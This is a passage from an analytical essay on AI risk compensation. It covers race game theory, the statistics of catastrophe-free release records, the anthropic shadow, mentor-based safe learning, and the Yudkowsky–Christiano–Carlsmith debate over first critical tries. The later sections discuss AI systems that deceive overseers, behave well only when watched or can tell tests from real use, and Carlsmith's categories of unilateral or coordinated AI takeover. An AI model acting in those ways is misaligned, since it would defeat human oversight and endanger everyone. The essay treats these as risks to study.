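Join, with an even chance of winning: 0.3 × (−50) + 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = −11.5

If nobody built AGI, the firm would get 0, which is better than either payoff, but it can't bring that about alone. The catastrophe lowers its payoff by 15 whatever it does, so only the prize affects its choice.

This works only if joining barely changes the risk of catastrophe. The firm would do better to stay out if its entry raised that risk from 30 percent to above about 36 percent. In a crowded race, one more firm presumably adds little risk, which fits the finding that firms race at a loss only when there are more than a certain number of them.

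Fear of catastrophe isn't holding such a firm back, so reducing that fear wouldn't make it go faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer. They also find that a firm that convincingly commits to going slower can get its rivals to slow down too, which may be why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

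*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) extends the same idea to two states competing for a prize that goes entirely to the winner. In the model, p is the chance that the AI does what its makers intend, V is the value of the prize, D is the damage from a catastrophe and I is the cost of deployment.

Deploy first: pV − (1 − p)D − I

Let the rival deploy: −(1 − p)D

The difference is pV − I, which doesn't depend on D. With p = 0.8, I = 1 and D = 100, each state prefers to go first once the prize is worth more than 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 26.25. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Raising D to 1,000 moves the top of this range to 251.25 but leaves the 1.25 threshold unchanged, so it deters no state from going first. Nuclear deterrence differs because a state that holds its fire survives, so a more destructive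 war gives it more reason to wait. Tan also expects that warning shots, AI disasters that people survive, won't deter states as long as the winner still takes everything.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that a state is sure its rival is about to deploy. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, at the same level of safety. But in the same model p rises with time spent on safety research, so if one state's waiting made the other more willing to wait, waiting would reduce the risk for both.

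### An alignment breakthrough between rival states

Suppose two states are holding back because each fears losing control of AI. Would they abandon that restraint if they came to believe that someone had solved the control problem?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. One of them will build AGI whatever they choose. The first to build it receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If at least one accelerates, c is subtracted from both countries' payoffs to account for the expected harm from loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers. The paper doesn't consider a breakthrough,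 but one is easy to add to the model.

A country that abandons mutual restraint gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) from its better chance of being first, and loses c. Mutual restraint can last only while c is larger than this gain. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| Shared cost c, as both countries see it | Payoff from holding back together | Payoff from breaking ranks | How sure each must be that the other will hold back |
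|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 53% |
| 20 | 60 | 56 | 80% |
| 10 | 60 | 66 | No level is enough |

If a breakthrough lowers c from 30 to 10, both countries abandon restraint and accelerate, and each ends up with 60 − 10 = 50. They are worse off than before, even though the breakthrough was real. If they were mistaken about the breakthrough and c is still 30, each gets only 30. A smaller advance that lowers c to 20 leaves restraint possible but much more fragile, because each country now has to be 80 percent sure that the other will hold back, instead of 53 percent.

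Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. Relaxing this assumption makes matters worse. If only one country believes in the breakthrough, it prefers to accelerate. The other still thinks c is 30, but against a rival that accelerates, it gets 30 by accelerating and 14 by holding back. It will therefore accelerate too if it merely suspects that its rival believes in the breakthrough.

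Tan's model adds a further push when a state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Going first then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

D × (own chance of success − rival's chance of success)

With D = 100 and chances of 90 and 80 percent, the premium is 10, which is more than the deployment cost of 1. Fear of catastrophe alone would therefore make the state want to deploy first, even if the prize were worth nothing. Giving the rival the safety method would remove the premium, though it would also lower c for both.

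All this makes the claim plausible, but restraint could survive a breakthrough. If misuse and the danger of war account for 20 of the original 30, restraint is still possible after control is solved, though less stable. The gain from building AGI first may also be smaller than it looks. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a state might get there first without gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The closer A is to B, the further c can fall before anyone is tempted to race.

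It matters, too, how bad the leaders think a catastrophe would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* looks at an agreement to build nothing, which can hold when

chance of doom > value of winning ÷ (value of winning + badness of doom)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. A breakthrough that cut the perceived risk from 15 percent to 5 percent would end the agreement for leaders with the 10 percent threshold but not for those with the 1 percent threshold. The post replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence needs a chance of doom well above 50 percent. By this formula, he would be right only about leaders who think winning is at least as good as doom is bad. Some leaders may think so, since, as a commenter on the post points out, a leader might hope superintelligence will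 save them from ageing and death.

Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about whether fear can restrain states at all, but much of the disagreement is about the starting point. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will accelerate. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the best response to an accelerating rival is also to accelerate, however large c is. States that are already racing are not holding back, so a breakthrough can't cause them to abandon restraint. If it actually lowers c from 30 to 10, each state is 20 better off.

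## What a record without catastrophe can show

The labs and states in these models act on beliefs about the danger. The most obvious evidence to check those beliefs against is that no AI catastrophe has happened so far. With a few assumptions, we can calculate how much reassurance this justifies, and after a few dozen releases it justifies little.

### Twenty safe releases

Suppose every release of a new AI system has the same hazard h, and that the releases are independent. The chance of getting through n of them safely is

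(1 − h)^n

A high hazard makes a long clean record unlikely, so a long clean record lets us rule out high hazards. The usual convention is to rule out any hazard that would have given the record less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. The 95 percent upper bound is therefore the h that solves

(1 − h)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − h) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When h is small, ln(1 − h) is close to −h, so

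h ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the risk of stroke could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

For 20 safe releases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15 percent. The exact bound at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 13.9 percent. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same formula. A lab with 20 safe releases therefore can't rule out a roughly one-in-seven chance of catastrophe on each release. Getting the bound below 10 percent takes 29 safe releases, below 1 percent takes 299, and below 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

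An upper bound isn't a best guess, and most people would think 14 percent too high. To get a best guess, we have to say what we believed beforehand. Suppose someone starts with even odds between two hypotheses: releases carry no hazard, or each carries a hazard of 10 percent. Ten safe releases were certain under the first hypothesis and had a chance of 0.9^10, or 35 percent, under the second. The probability of the dangerous hypothesis is now

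0.35 ÷ (1 + 0.35) = 26 percent

The table gives the same calculation for longer records, and for a dangerous hypothesis of only 1 percent per release.

| Safe releases so far | Probability left on a 10% hazard | Probability left on a 1% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 47% |
| 20 | 11% | 45% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 27% |

A 1 percent chance of losing everything on each release would be appalling, yet 20 safe releases barely count against it.

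Few people could write down a complete set of prior beliefs about a hazard. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, uses a method that needs only a partial belief, such as being 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The method assumes the complete set of beliefs that fits this statement and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. Suppose a lab is 80 percent confident that the hazard per release is below 1 in 1,000, and wants to know how confident it can be that the hazard is below 1 percent. The most pessimistic assumption puts the other 20 percent of its belief just above 1 percent. Twenty safe releases then raise the lab's confidence from 80 percent to 83 percent, so nearly all of it still comes from what the lab believed before the first release.

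### When every release is different

Both calculations raise 1 − h to the power n, which assumes that h is the same in every trial. *R-BED* therefore restricts its bound to independent trials under the system's real operating conditions. But companies release a new AI system because it differs from the last one, usually by being more capable, so h may change from one release to the next.

If the hazard differs from release to release, the chance of a clean record is (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ). From a clean record, we can rule out only that the past hazards added up to more than about 3, and that sum doesn't include the hazard of the next release.

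Suppose the first release has a hazard of 0.1 percent, and the hazard doubles with each release. A lab has a 57 percent chance of getting through nine releases safely. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 28 percent on the hazard, but the tenth release has a hazard of 51 percent.

The Bayesian calculation fails in the same way. Suppose the choice is between no hazard and a hazard that begins only with the eleventh release, when the system becomes capable enough to escape control. Both hypotheses predict ten safe releases with certainty, so ten safe releases leave the odds unchanged. The error can also go the other way. If safety work is steadily reducing the hazard, the rule of three overstates the danger of the next release. To do better, we would need some reason to think that old systems resemble new ones in the ways that matter, and AI researchers disagree about whether they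 do.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from an existing model and accumulates each month the model is in use. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody has seen yet. A year without catastrophe under one model is evidence about that model's state hazard, though the exact upper bound is still 22 percent a month. It provides hardly any evidence about the step hazard of moving to the next model.

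A model that has been out for three weeks shouldn't count as a safe release if the worst harm it could do would take a year to happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns against a similar mistake, which is concluding that a drug is harmless because a trial detected no harm. Reviewers should first check how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

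### Do survivors have a biased record?

Nobody could ever look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate such risks when they judge them from their own history. ("Anthropic" here means "having to do with observers" and has no connection with the AI company.)

Their example is a supervolcano like Toba in Sumatra, which erupted about 74,000 years ago and may have reduced humanity to around a thousand people. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of such an eruption in a million years, and a 10 percent chance that people survive it. Out of 100 planets like ours, 50 have no eruption, and people survive on five of the 50 that do. Of the 55 planets that still have people, only five, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their past, while the true chance of an eruption is 50 percent, or 5.5 times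 as high.

If nobody could survive an eruption, every planet with people on it would have no eruptions in its record, however high the true chance of one. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events certain to wipe us out.

Hut and Rees argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies than any collider's for about 4.5 billion years, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues reply that we would find the Earth intact however often such collisions destroy planets, because we could not be here if ours had been destroyed. They write mainly about natural disasters and say that deep history holds little information about most man-made ones. But their argument seems to fit AI very well, since anyone alive to count past AI releases will find that none of them killed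 everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that this argument leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors do see fewer disasters than they should expect from the true rate. But their survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

We can check this with the supervolcano. Suppose people have been around for eleven periods of a million years each and find one eruption in their past. The naive estimate of the chance of an eruption is one in eleven per period. The corrected estimate would be 5.5 times as high, or one in two.

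| | If the true chance is 1 in 11 | If the true chance is 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving all eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% |
| Finding exactly one eruption, given survival | 10% | 39% |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.05% |

The middle row, which contains the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe, favours the dangerous hypothesis by about four to one. The top row favours the safer hypothesis by about 280 to one. Together, the two rows favour the safer hypothesis by 72 to one, which is exactly the ratio we would get by counting eruptions and ignoring survival.

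Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars, who would be alive whatever happened on Earth. She can use Earth's record to estimate the chance of an eruption. Someone on Earth with the same facts has no good reason to reach a different answer just because an earlier disaster would have prevented him from being born.

An online post, *against anthropic shadow*, uses Russian roulette to show that survival is evidence about risk. You pick one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. If you pull the trigger and survive, you probably have the safer gun, which is a reason to keep it for the second round. People who keep the same gun have about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while people who switch have a chance of about 1 in 1,000, because they are sure to use the dangerous gun once.

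The earlier Bayesian example also holds for survivors. In a set of 1,000 hypothetical worlds, half have no hazard and half have a 10 percent chance of catastrophe at each release. After ten releases, all 500 safe worlds remain, along with about 174 of the dangerous ones. Dangerous worlds make up 26 percent of the 674 that survive, which matches the original figure, so survivors who believe that figure are right.

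Something like the anthropic shadow can be defended only on special assumptions. According to Thomas's *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a great many inhabited planets would have to share the same unknown hazard, so that some survive however high it is. We would also have to consider ourselves a random draw from only the observers at the same point in their planet's history as us. With a broader group of observers, the effect disappears or turns into a different argument. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Thomas admits that his analysis depends on a contested choice about when to match one's beliefs to known chances. The post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* calculates the risk of nuclear extinction in the Cold War under the two main theories of how to reason about one's own existence. If a 99 percent risk and a 10 percent risk are equally likely at the start,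 both theories make the lower risk 90 times as likely as the higher one after survival.

The objections seem right to me about AI releases, so the rule of three needs no extra correction to account for our having survived. A long record without catastrophe can therefore be quite reassuring. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, so by the rule of three the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 67,000, if it has been constant. Advanced AI has no record nearly that long.

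A transport ministry can see road deaths rise as well as fall, but a count of one-time catastrophes is zero whenever anyone can use it. Each safe release is a small but valid reason for a developer to relax its precautions, and the count can never be a reason to tighten them again.

### Learning when one mistake is final

Most computer programs that learn by acting face the same problem. The standard theory deals with it by assuming that no mistake is final, so the program can try everything and keep what works.

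*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows what goes wrong without that assumption. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one button leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the learner can't tell which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result. Some earlier methods avoid this problem by judging the learner only on what it does after its past mistakes. By that standard, a learner in Hell is doing perfectly well, because none of its actions there can change its reward.

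An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), gives the learner a mentor. At each step, the learner meets a new situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the learner never sees that probability. The product of these probabilities over all the steps is the learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

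Over a long enough run, the gap between the learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's should shrink to zero, and so should the share of steps on which the learner asks for help. These goals are much stricter than the usual standard, which only requires the average loss per step to shrink and so allows any number of disasters if they become rare enough.

The learner has a chance only if it can apply an answer from the mentor to more than one situation. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, but less reliable the more the situations differ.

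Even so, they first show that, in the worst case, a learner that asks the mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

Suppose the possible situations lie along a line divided into 10,000 sections. Each section has its own correct action, and knowing it for one section reveals nothing about the others. The learner faces a million situations and asks for the correct action 1,000 times, so it gets answers for at most a tenth of the sections. Elsewhere it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. If each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, then after around 450,000 wrong guesses, its chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

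The second result is more hopeful. The worst case depends on the mentor's behaviour having no pattern that would let the learner predict it from a limited number of answers. If the behaviour is regular enough for a program to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes aren't final, then a program can also learn it when they are. The method has two parts:

1. The learner keeps a set of candidate rules for what the mentor would do. It occasionally asks for an answer and gives more weight to the rules that predicted it.
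2. Before acting on a rule, it checks whether the mentor has ever chosen that action in a similar situation. If not, it asks.

The first part keeps mistakes rare, and the second keeps each one small. Together they reduce both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps with a question to zero.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. When a situation takes ten numbers to describe, halving the guaranteed limit on the extra risk takes roughly two million times as many steps, ignoring a slowly changing factor. The learner may do better in practice, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

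The 2025 paper extends the result to learners that must achieve a goal as well as avoid disaster. It proves that a learner with a mentor can earn nearly as much reward as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some errors are permanent and nobody resets the learner.

### Who could be the mentor for AI?

For many uses of AI, a person who already does the job can supervise it. Plaut and colleagues mention a doctor supervising AI surgeons and a human driver ready to take over a self-driving car. These people know what is safe from long experience in a profession where each mistake affected one patient or one car.

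Nobody has that kind of experience of releasing an AI system that could escape human control. Outside experts can point out dangers that a lab has missed, but they have never seen such a release go well or badly either. An older and more trusted AI model could answer questions quickly and cheaply, but it would need to understand a system more capable than itself. A government could act as mentor by refusing permission, since the theory doesn't require a mentor to get good results. But the theory guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as its mentor, so a lab whose mentor always refuses learns not to release anything.

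Also, the learner asks the mentor fewer questions only when new situations resemble old ones. A lab building the most capable system is by definition in an unfamiliar situation, so under the second part of the method it should ask every time. The mentor could still be very useful for the thousands of smaller decisions that resemble earlier ones, such as whether to let a system run a particular kind of code.

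Plaut, Zhu and Russell think high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If there isn't one, they write, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether."

### Learning about a technology before it does its worst

Some economists study the same problem for a whole society, which has to decide how fast to adopt a technology while it learns whether the technology is harmful. Their advice depends heavily on how they think that information arrives.

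In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) sort earlier work by how it assumes people learn about a technology's dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn by waiting, as the dangers become known over time. Gans (2025) assumes that people learn by doing and must use the technology to discover its harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow both kinds of learning at once, since a side effect may appear only after many people have used a technology for many years.

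In a made-up example, a technology is equally likely to be good, and worth 10 a year at full scale, or bad, and worth −30 a year. Society can expand its use but never reduce it, and plans over a ten-year horizon.

| Plan | Expected total over ten years |
|---|---|
| Go to full scale at once | −100 |
| Never use it | 0 |
| Wait a year, if waiting reveals which kind it is | +45 |
| Use it at a tenth of full scale for a year, if use reveals which kind it is | +30.5 |

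Waiting a year can improve the decision only if the information comes with time rather than use, and in that case the trial does needless harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo then add a firm that may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. They show that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. This limit caps how far the firm may expand in each period and changes as new information comes in. The firm can still choose to go slower, which keeps open the option of stopping before it has gone too far, and society benefits from that too.

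Such a cap would also limit risk compensation, because a firm that privately became convinced its systems were safe would still have to stay under the cap until the regulator had seen enough evidence to raise it.

These approaches work only if useful information arrives before the disaster. Learning by waiting requires that people can discover the danger without expanding the technology further. Learning by doing requires that limited use is survivable and gives some warning of what full use would bring. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a bad technology does more harm the more widely people use it, but it never causes a sudden, final catastrophe, so the regulator can always stop at the present scale. In the example, the trial looks attractive because a bad technology does only 3 a year of harm at a tenth of full scale. If the trial itself could cause a one-shot catastrophe, the regulator would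 learn of the danger too late to prevent it.

### Safety gains that nobody has measured

Gan considers another unknown, which is how much protection a month of safety research provides. AI companies and governments may want to promise to limit both the monthly hazard and the delay to development. Whether they can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan points out that nobody has ever measured this in units of hazard.

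In Gan's main scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows if nobody did any safety research. Bringing it within the limit means halving the hazard nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a lab devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes at least 17 of the allowed 30 months. If safety research is half as productive, the work takes more than 34 months and the lab must break one of its promises. The 2.9-month figure comes from fitting Gan's model to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from an experiment.

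Risk compensation is measured as the share of a safety gain that riskier behavior offsets, so measuring it requires an estimate of the gain. If nobody knows whether a new alignment method cut the hazard by 5 percent or by half, nobody can say what share of the gain a lab gave up by releasing a more dangerous system. The record of releases can't provide that estimate. Even showing with 95 percent confidence that the hazard is below 1 percent per release would take 299 safe releases of similar systems, more than any lab is going to make.

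Tests can provide better evidence of a safeguard's effect than a record without catastrophe. *R-BED* describes a comparison in which researchers run the same tests with a safeguard on and off. In its invented example, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. The observed rate of harm is 24 times lower with the safeguard, but with so few tests, a cautious estimate is only that it cuts the risk to 41 percent or less of its original level. This is still a safety gain measured without a catastrophe, though it applies only to the kinds of failure the researchers thought to test.

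## The dispute over whether AI safety allows only one try

Researchers can test today's AI systems thousands of times and fix what goes wrong. If a system could overpower humanity, its first bad failure might leave nobody to fix it. One of the oldest disputes in AI safety is how much tests on weaker systems help with stronger ones. The dispute matters for risk compensation because developers who relax their precautions too much can learn this before a catastrophe only if earlier tests and failures are a good guide to how such a powerful system will behave.

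### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gives more than forty reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He traces most of the danger to one of them, which is that people must get alignment right on the *first critical try*, the first occasion on which nobody could undo a failure. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

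1. People can learn all sorts of things from weaker systems, because they survive the failures.
2. Sooner or later somebody runs a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong.
3. Developers can't train that system by letting it fail and correcting it, so they have to rely on methods they worked out on weaker systems.
4. The stronger system differs from the weaker ones in ways that can make those methods break.
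5. If the methods break, nobody gets to try again.

Yudkowsky expects that people would solve alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, and that the solutions might be simple. He points out that for decades most researchers built neural networks with a fragile mathematical function, when a much simpler one that turns negative numbers into zero works better. They could take decades to make the change because a bad neural network killed nobody.

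Step 4 needs the most defence. One argument for it is that a more powerful system has options a weaker one lacks. A weak system has no real chance of taking over the world, so nobody can see what it would do with one. Yudkowsky compares testing a weak system to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, since a patient thief would return the ten. Developers could stage a fake opportunity and train the system to turn it down, but he expects that training to fail when the opportunity is real.

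A system might also behave well because people are watching. Lacking a better estimate, Yudkowsky guesses that about half the alignment problems of a superintelligence would appear only after this kind of deception had become possible. Developers would then have to predict those problems, produce them early in a laboratory, and find solutions that still work on the superintelligence itself.

### What the loss of Mars Observer shows

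Yudkowsky took up the subject again in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), where he argues that a project can allow plenty of learning beforehand but only one real attempt. One of his cases is Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted.

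NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and understood the relevant physics and chemistry very well. This presumably prevented many other failures. But tests on Earth couldn't fully reproduce eleven months of slow leakage without gravity, so the engineers first encountered the problem during the mission.

The case shows that careful people can learn a lot and still not learn enough. It can't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky picked a mission that failed. Another of his cases, the Viking 1 lander, was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars. It worked there for six years before a faulty software update cut it off from Earth.

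Yudkowsky attributes such successes to good engineers attempting only what they understand well enough to have a chance at. He argues that AI developers know far less about what goes on inside their models than NASA knew about space. That is a good reason to think alignment is harder than spaceflight, but we can't infer how much harder from the loss of one probe.

### Christiano and Marks on learning beforehand

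Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied to the 2022 list the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and thinks Yudkowsky often confuses the two claims. Researchers already have, for example, small-scale models of how alignment fails and standards for understanding a model's inner workings that they can't yet meet. Both give them problems to work on and a way to see whether they are improving.

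Christiano also disputes the leap in step 4 from training a weak system straight to a superintelligence. He argues that developers keep training as capability gradually rises, so a method has to carry over only from each system to a slightly stronger one.

In the 2026 post, Yudkowsky answers such arguments by pointing out that a gradual process can still end in one final failure. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but it usually gets only one chance to survive as a business. This is true, but it doesn't refute Christiano's point, since a company that has redesigned its shoe twenty times is more likely to survive than one that has never redesigned it.

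Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance like any other problem. If they fail to solve it, the later problems hardly matter, because the deception is already fatal. If they succeed, they can see the later problems and work on them. So the hidden half of Yudkowsky's list adds little to the risk from deception alone. This is a good reply, but it assumes that developers would have time to work on the later problems once they could see them. Yudkowsky expects fast gains in capability to bring many of them at once.

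Christiano still considers the risk serious, and wrote at the time that he put the chance of losing control closer to 20 percent than to 99.99 percent. He also thinks the first critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, because a company can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to. A driver notices bad brakes whether or not he wants to, but a company has to look for signs that its alignment methods will fail and then act on what it finds.

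Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, had complained in a comment on Christiano's essay that talk of a first critical try downplays trial and error on the tries that aren't critical. He restated his view in the discussion under *Irretrievability*. At each level of AI capability, he wrote, there is some probability of an unrecoverable catastrophe, and people can change that probability a good deal by preparing with weaker systems. They can do alignment research on those systems, put them to useful work, and strengthen the world's defences. The process repeats for a limited number of rounds, until there is a catastrophe or people hand over to AI systems that can manage the rest.

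Marks's version replaces the single try with a series of hazards. With five rounds and a 10 percent hazard in each, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. Every round is still a critical try, but preparation makes a large difference. If it halves the hazard in each round, the chance rises to 77 percent.

Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that Marks and Christiano had answered a different question from the one he raised. Yudkowsky accepts that people learn about alignment from experiments, but doubts that they learn enough. Suppose Alice asks whether a gallery will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent, and Bob tells her not to downplay the importance of selling paintings. Alice already knows that sales pay the rent, so Bob hasn't answered her question.

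That is a fair account of what he wrote about the first critical try. But Marks's complaint had some basis, because other parts of the 2022 list are very pessimistic about what weaker systems can teach. Marks concluded that he and Yudkowsky disagree about how much preparation helps, and that the 2026 post does nothing to settle this. He seems to be right, since the post explains why a lot of learning might fall short but doesn't estimate how much AI developers will get or need.

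### What makes a try critical

Some of the confusion comes from the phrase itself. Two years after the original exchange, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished several of its meanings in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He calls any action that relies on an assumption a critical try if being wrong about the assumption would be disastrous. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, and someone who wrongly assumes the water is safe won't learn from the mistake. Poison is so unlikely that nobody worries about it.

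By the same reasoning, every existential risk involves a critical try, since by definition nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives the example of a small science experiment near a supervolcano. If it somehow set off an eruption that killed everyone, there would be no second experiment, but the evidence indicates that it won't. Having only one try is not in itself a reason to expect failure, so someone who fears the first critical try in AI also needs a reason to think that failure is fairly likely.

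People sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, and Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example. They usually do it by practising in similar enough conditions with lower stakes. He thinks the real worry about AI is that this kind of practice might not work.

Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point where AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Before that point, people are safe because AI can't take over. After it, they depend on AI not choosing to. The change may be gradual, with each new system having a somewhat better chance of succeeding, and nobody may know when it happens. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways in which AI systems could hold such power:

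| Kind of decisive power | What it means | Prospects of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Best of the four, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist any single system |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together and is able to coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if many AIs separately sought power at around the same time | Harder still, because preventing AIs from coordinating isn't enough |
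| Long-term correlation | The same, but with the attempts spread over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and respond |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over the world. But defending against a superintelligent hacker might require other superintelligent systems, which could become the danger themselves if they all worked together. People could monitor the channels through which AIs communicate, or rely more on defences that aren't AI agents. He still thinks some group of AIs will probably be able to take over eventually if development continues without slowing.

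AIs' attempts to take power can be correlated even if the AIs haven't agreed to act together. A war might give many of them an opening at once, or one AI's visible bid for power might prompt others to make their own. If one AI escapes from a laboratory and another escapes in a different country six months later, people may have dealt with the first by then, but they may not have if the escapes are a few days apart.

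Limiting what each AI can do also preserves feedback. If no AI could take over alone, one that tried would probably fail, giving people a warning they could study. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 post asked whether an AI's first takeover attempt would also suffer from being a first try. Presumably it would, which makes an early failed attempt somewhat more likely. But another reader pointed out that the winner of a war only has to make fewer mistakes than the loser, and doubted that a failed takeover would lead to lasting protection against the next one.

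### Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

Yudkowsky, Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith all accept that people can learn from weaker systems and that some failures would be final. They disagree about how far evidence from weaker systems applies to stronger ones.

A commenter on *Irretrievability* treats being "first" as a matter of degree. The commenter's examples range from sending new astronauts up in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely, which is hardly a first try, to launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever reached space, which very much is. The commenter puts the first AI system able to take over much closer to the rocket launch, partly because developers usually change several things from one model to the next without testing each change thoroughly.

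The commenter's other main reason is that an AI system may be able to tell a test from real use. A space capsule would pose the same problem if its software contained a setting that was always 1 during tests and 0 when astronauts were aboard, the setting affected many other parts of the program, and no engineer could read the code. A hundred perfect test flights would then give the engineers little reason to trust the first flight with people in it. No real capsule works like this, so Mars Observer can't illustrate this difference between AI systems and spacecraft.

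Marks thinks AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to catch the deception and improve their methods. Christiano similarly doubts that a system could hide its abilities while waiting for a chance to act, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things and so select against systems that hold back. But this argument doesn't rule out a system that shows everything it can do and behaves well only while people are watching.

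Developers can check whether lessons from one model have held for the next, and a good record would count in favour of Christiano and Marks. But every comparison so far is between two systems that couldn't take over, so even a perfect record wouldn't test the step that most worries Yudkowsky. The safe-learning proofs have a similar limit, since a learner can apply its mentor's answers only to situations like those it has already met.

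A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Take an alignment method that has a 50 percent chance of working on a system able to take over. If it works there, assume that it also passes every test on weaker systems. If it has a fatal flaw, the tests reveal the flaw with probability t. After a pass, the chance that the method works is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − t)) = 1 ÷ (2 − t)

| Chance t that tests on weaker systems reveal a fatal flaw | Chance that the method works, after a pass |
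|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% |

Christiano and Marks hope that developers are near the bottom of the table, while Yudkowsky fears that they are near the top. Repeating the tests helps only if each repetition has a fresh chance of finding the flaw. If a system misbehaves only when it is strong or unwatched, repeating tests while it is weak and watched will not reveal the problem.

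### What this means for risk compensation

If lessons carry over well, developers are much like drivers with new brakes. They can overestimate a safety method, but tests, small failures and near misses can correct them before anything terrible happens. They would still compensate, but in response to roughly the right level of danger.

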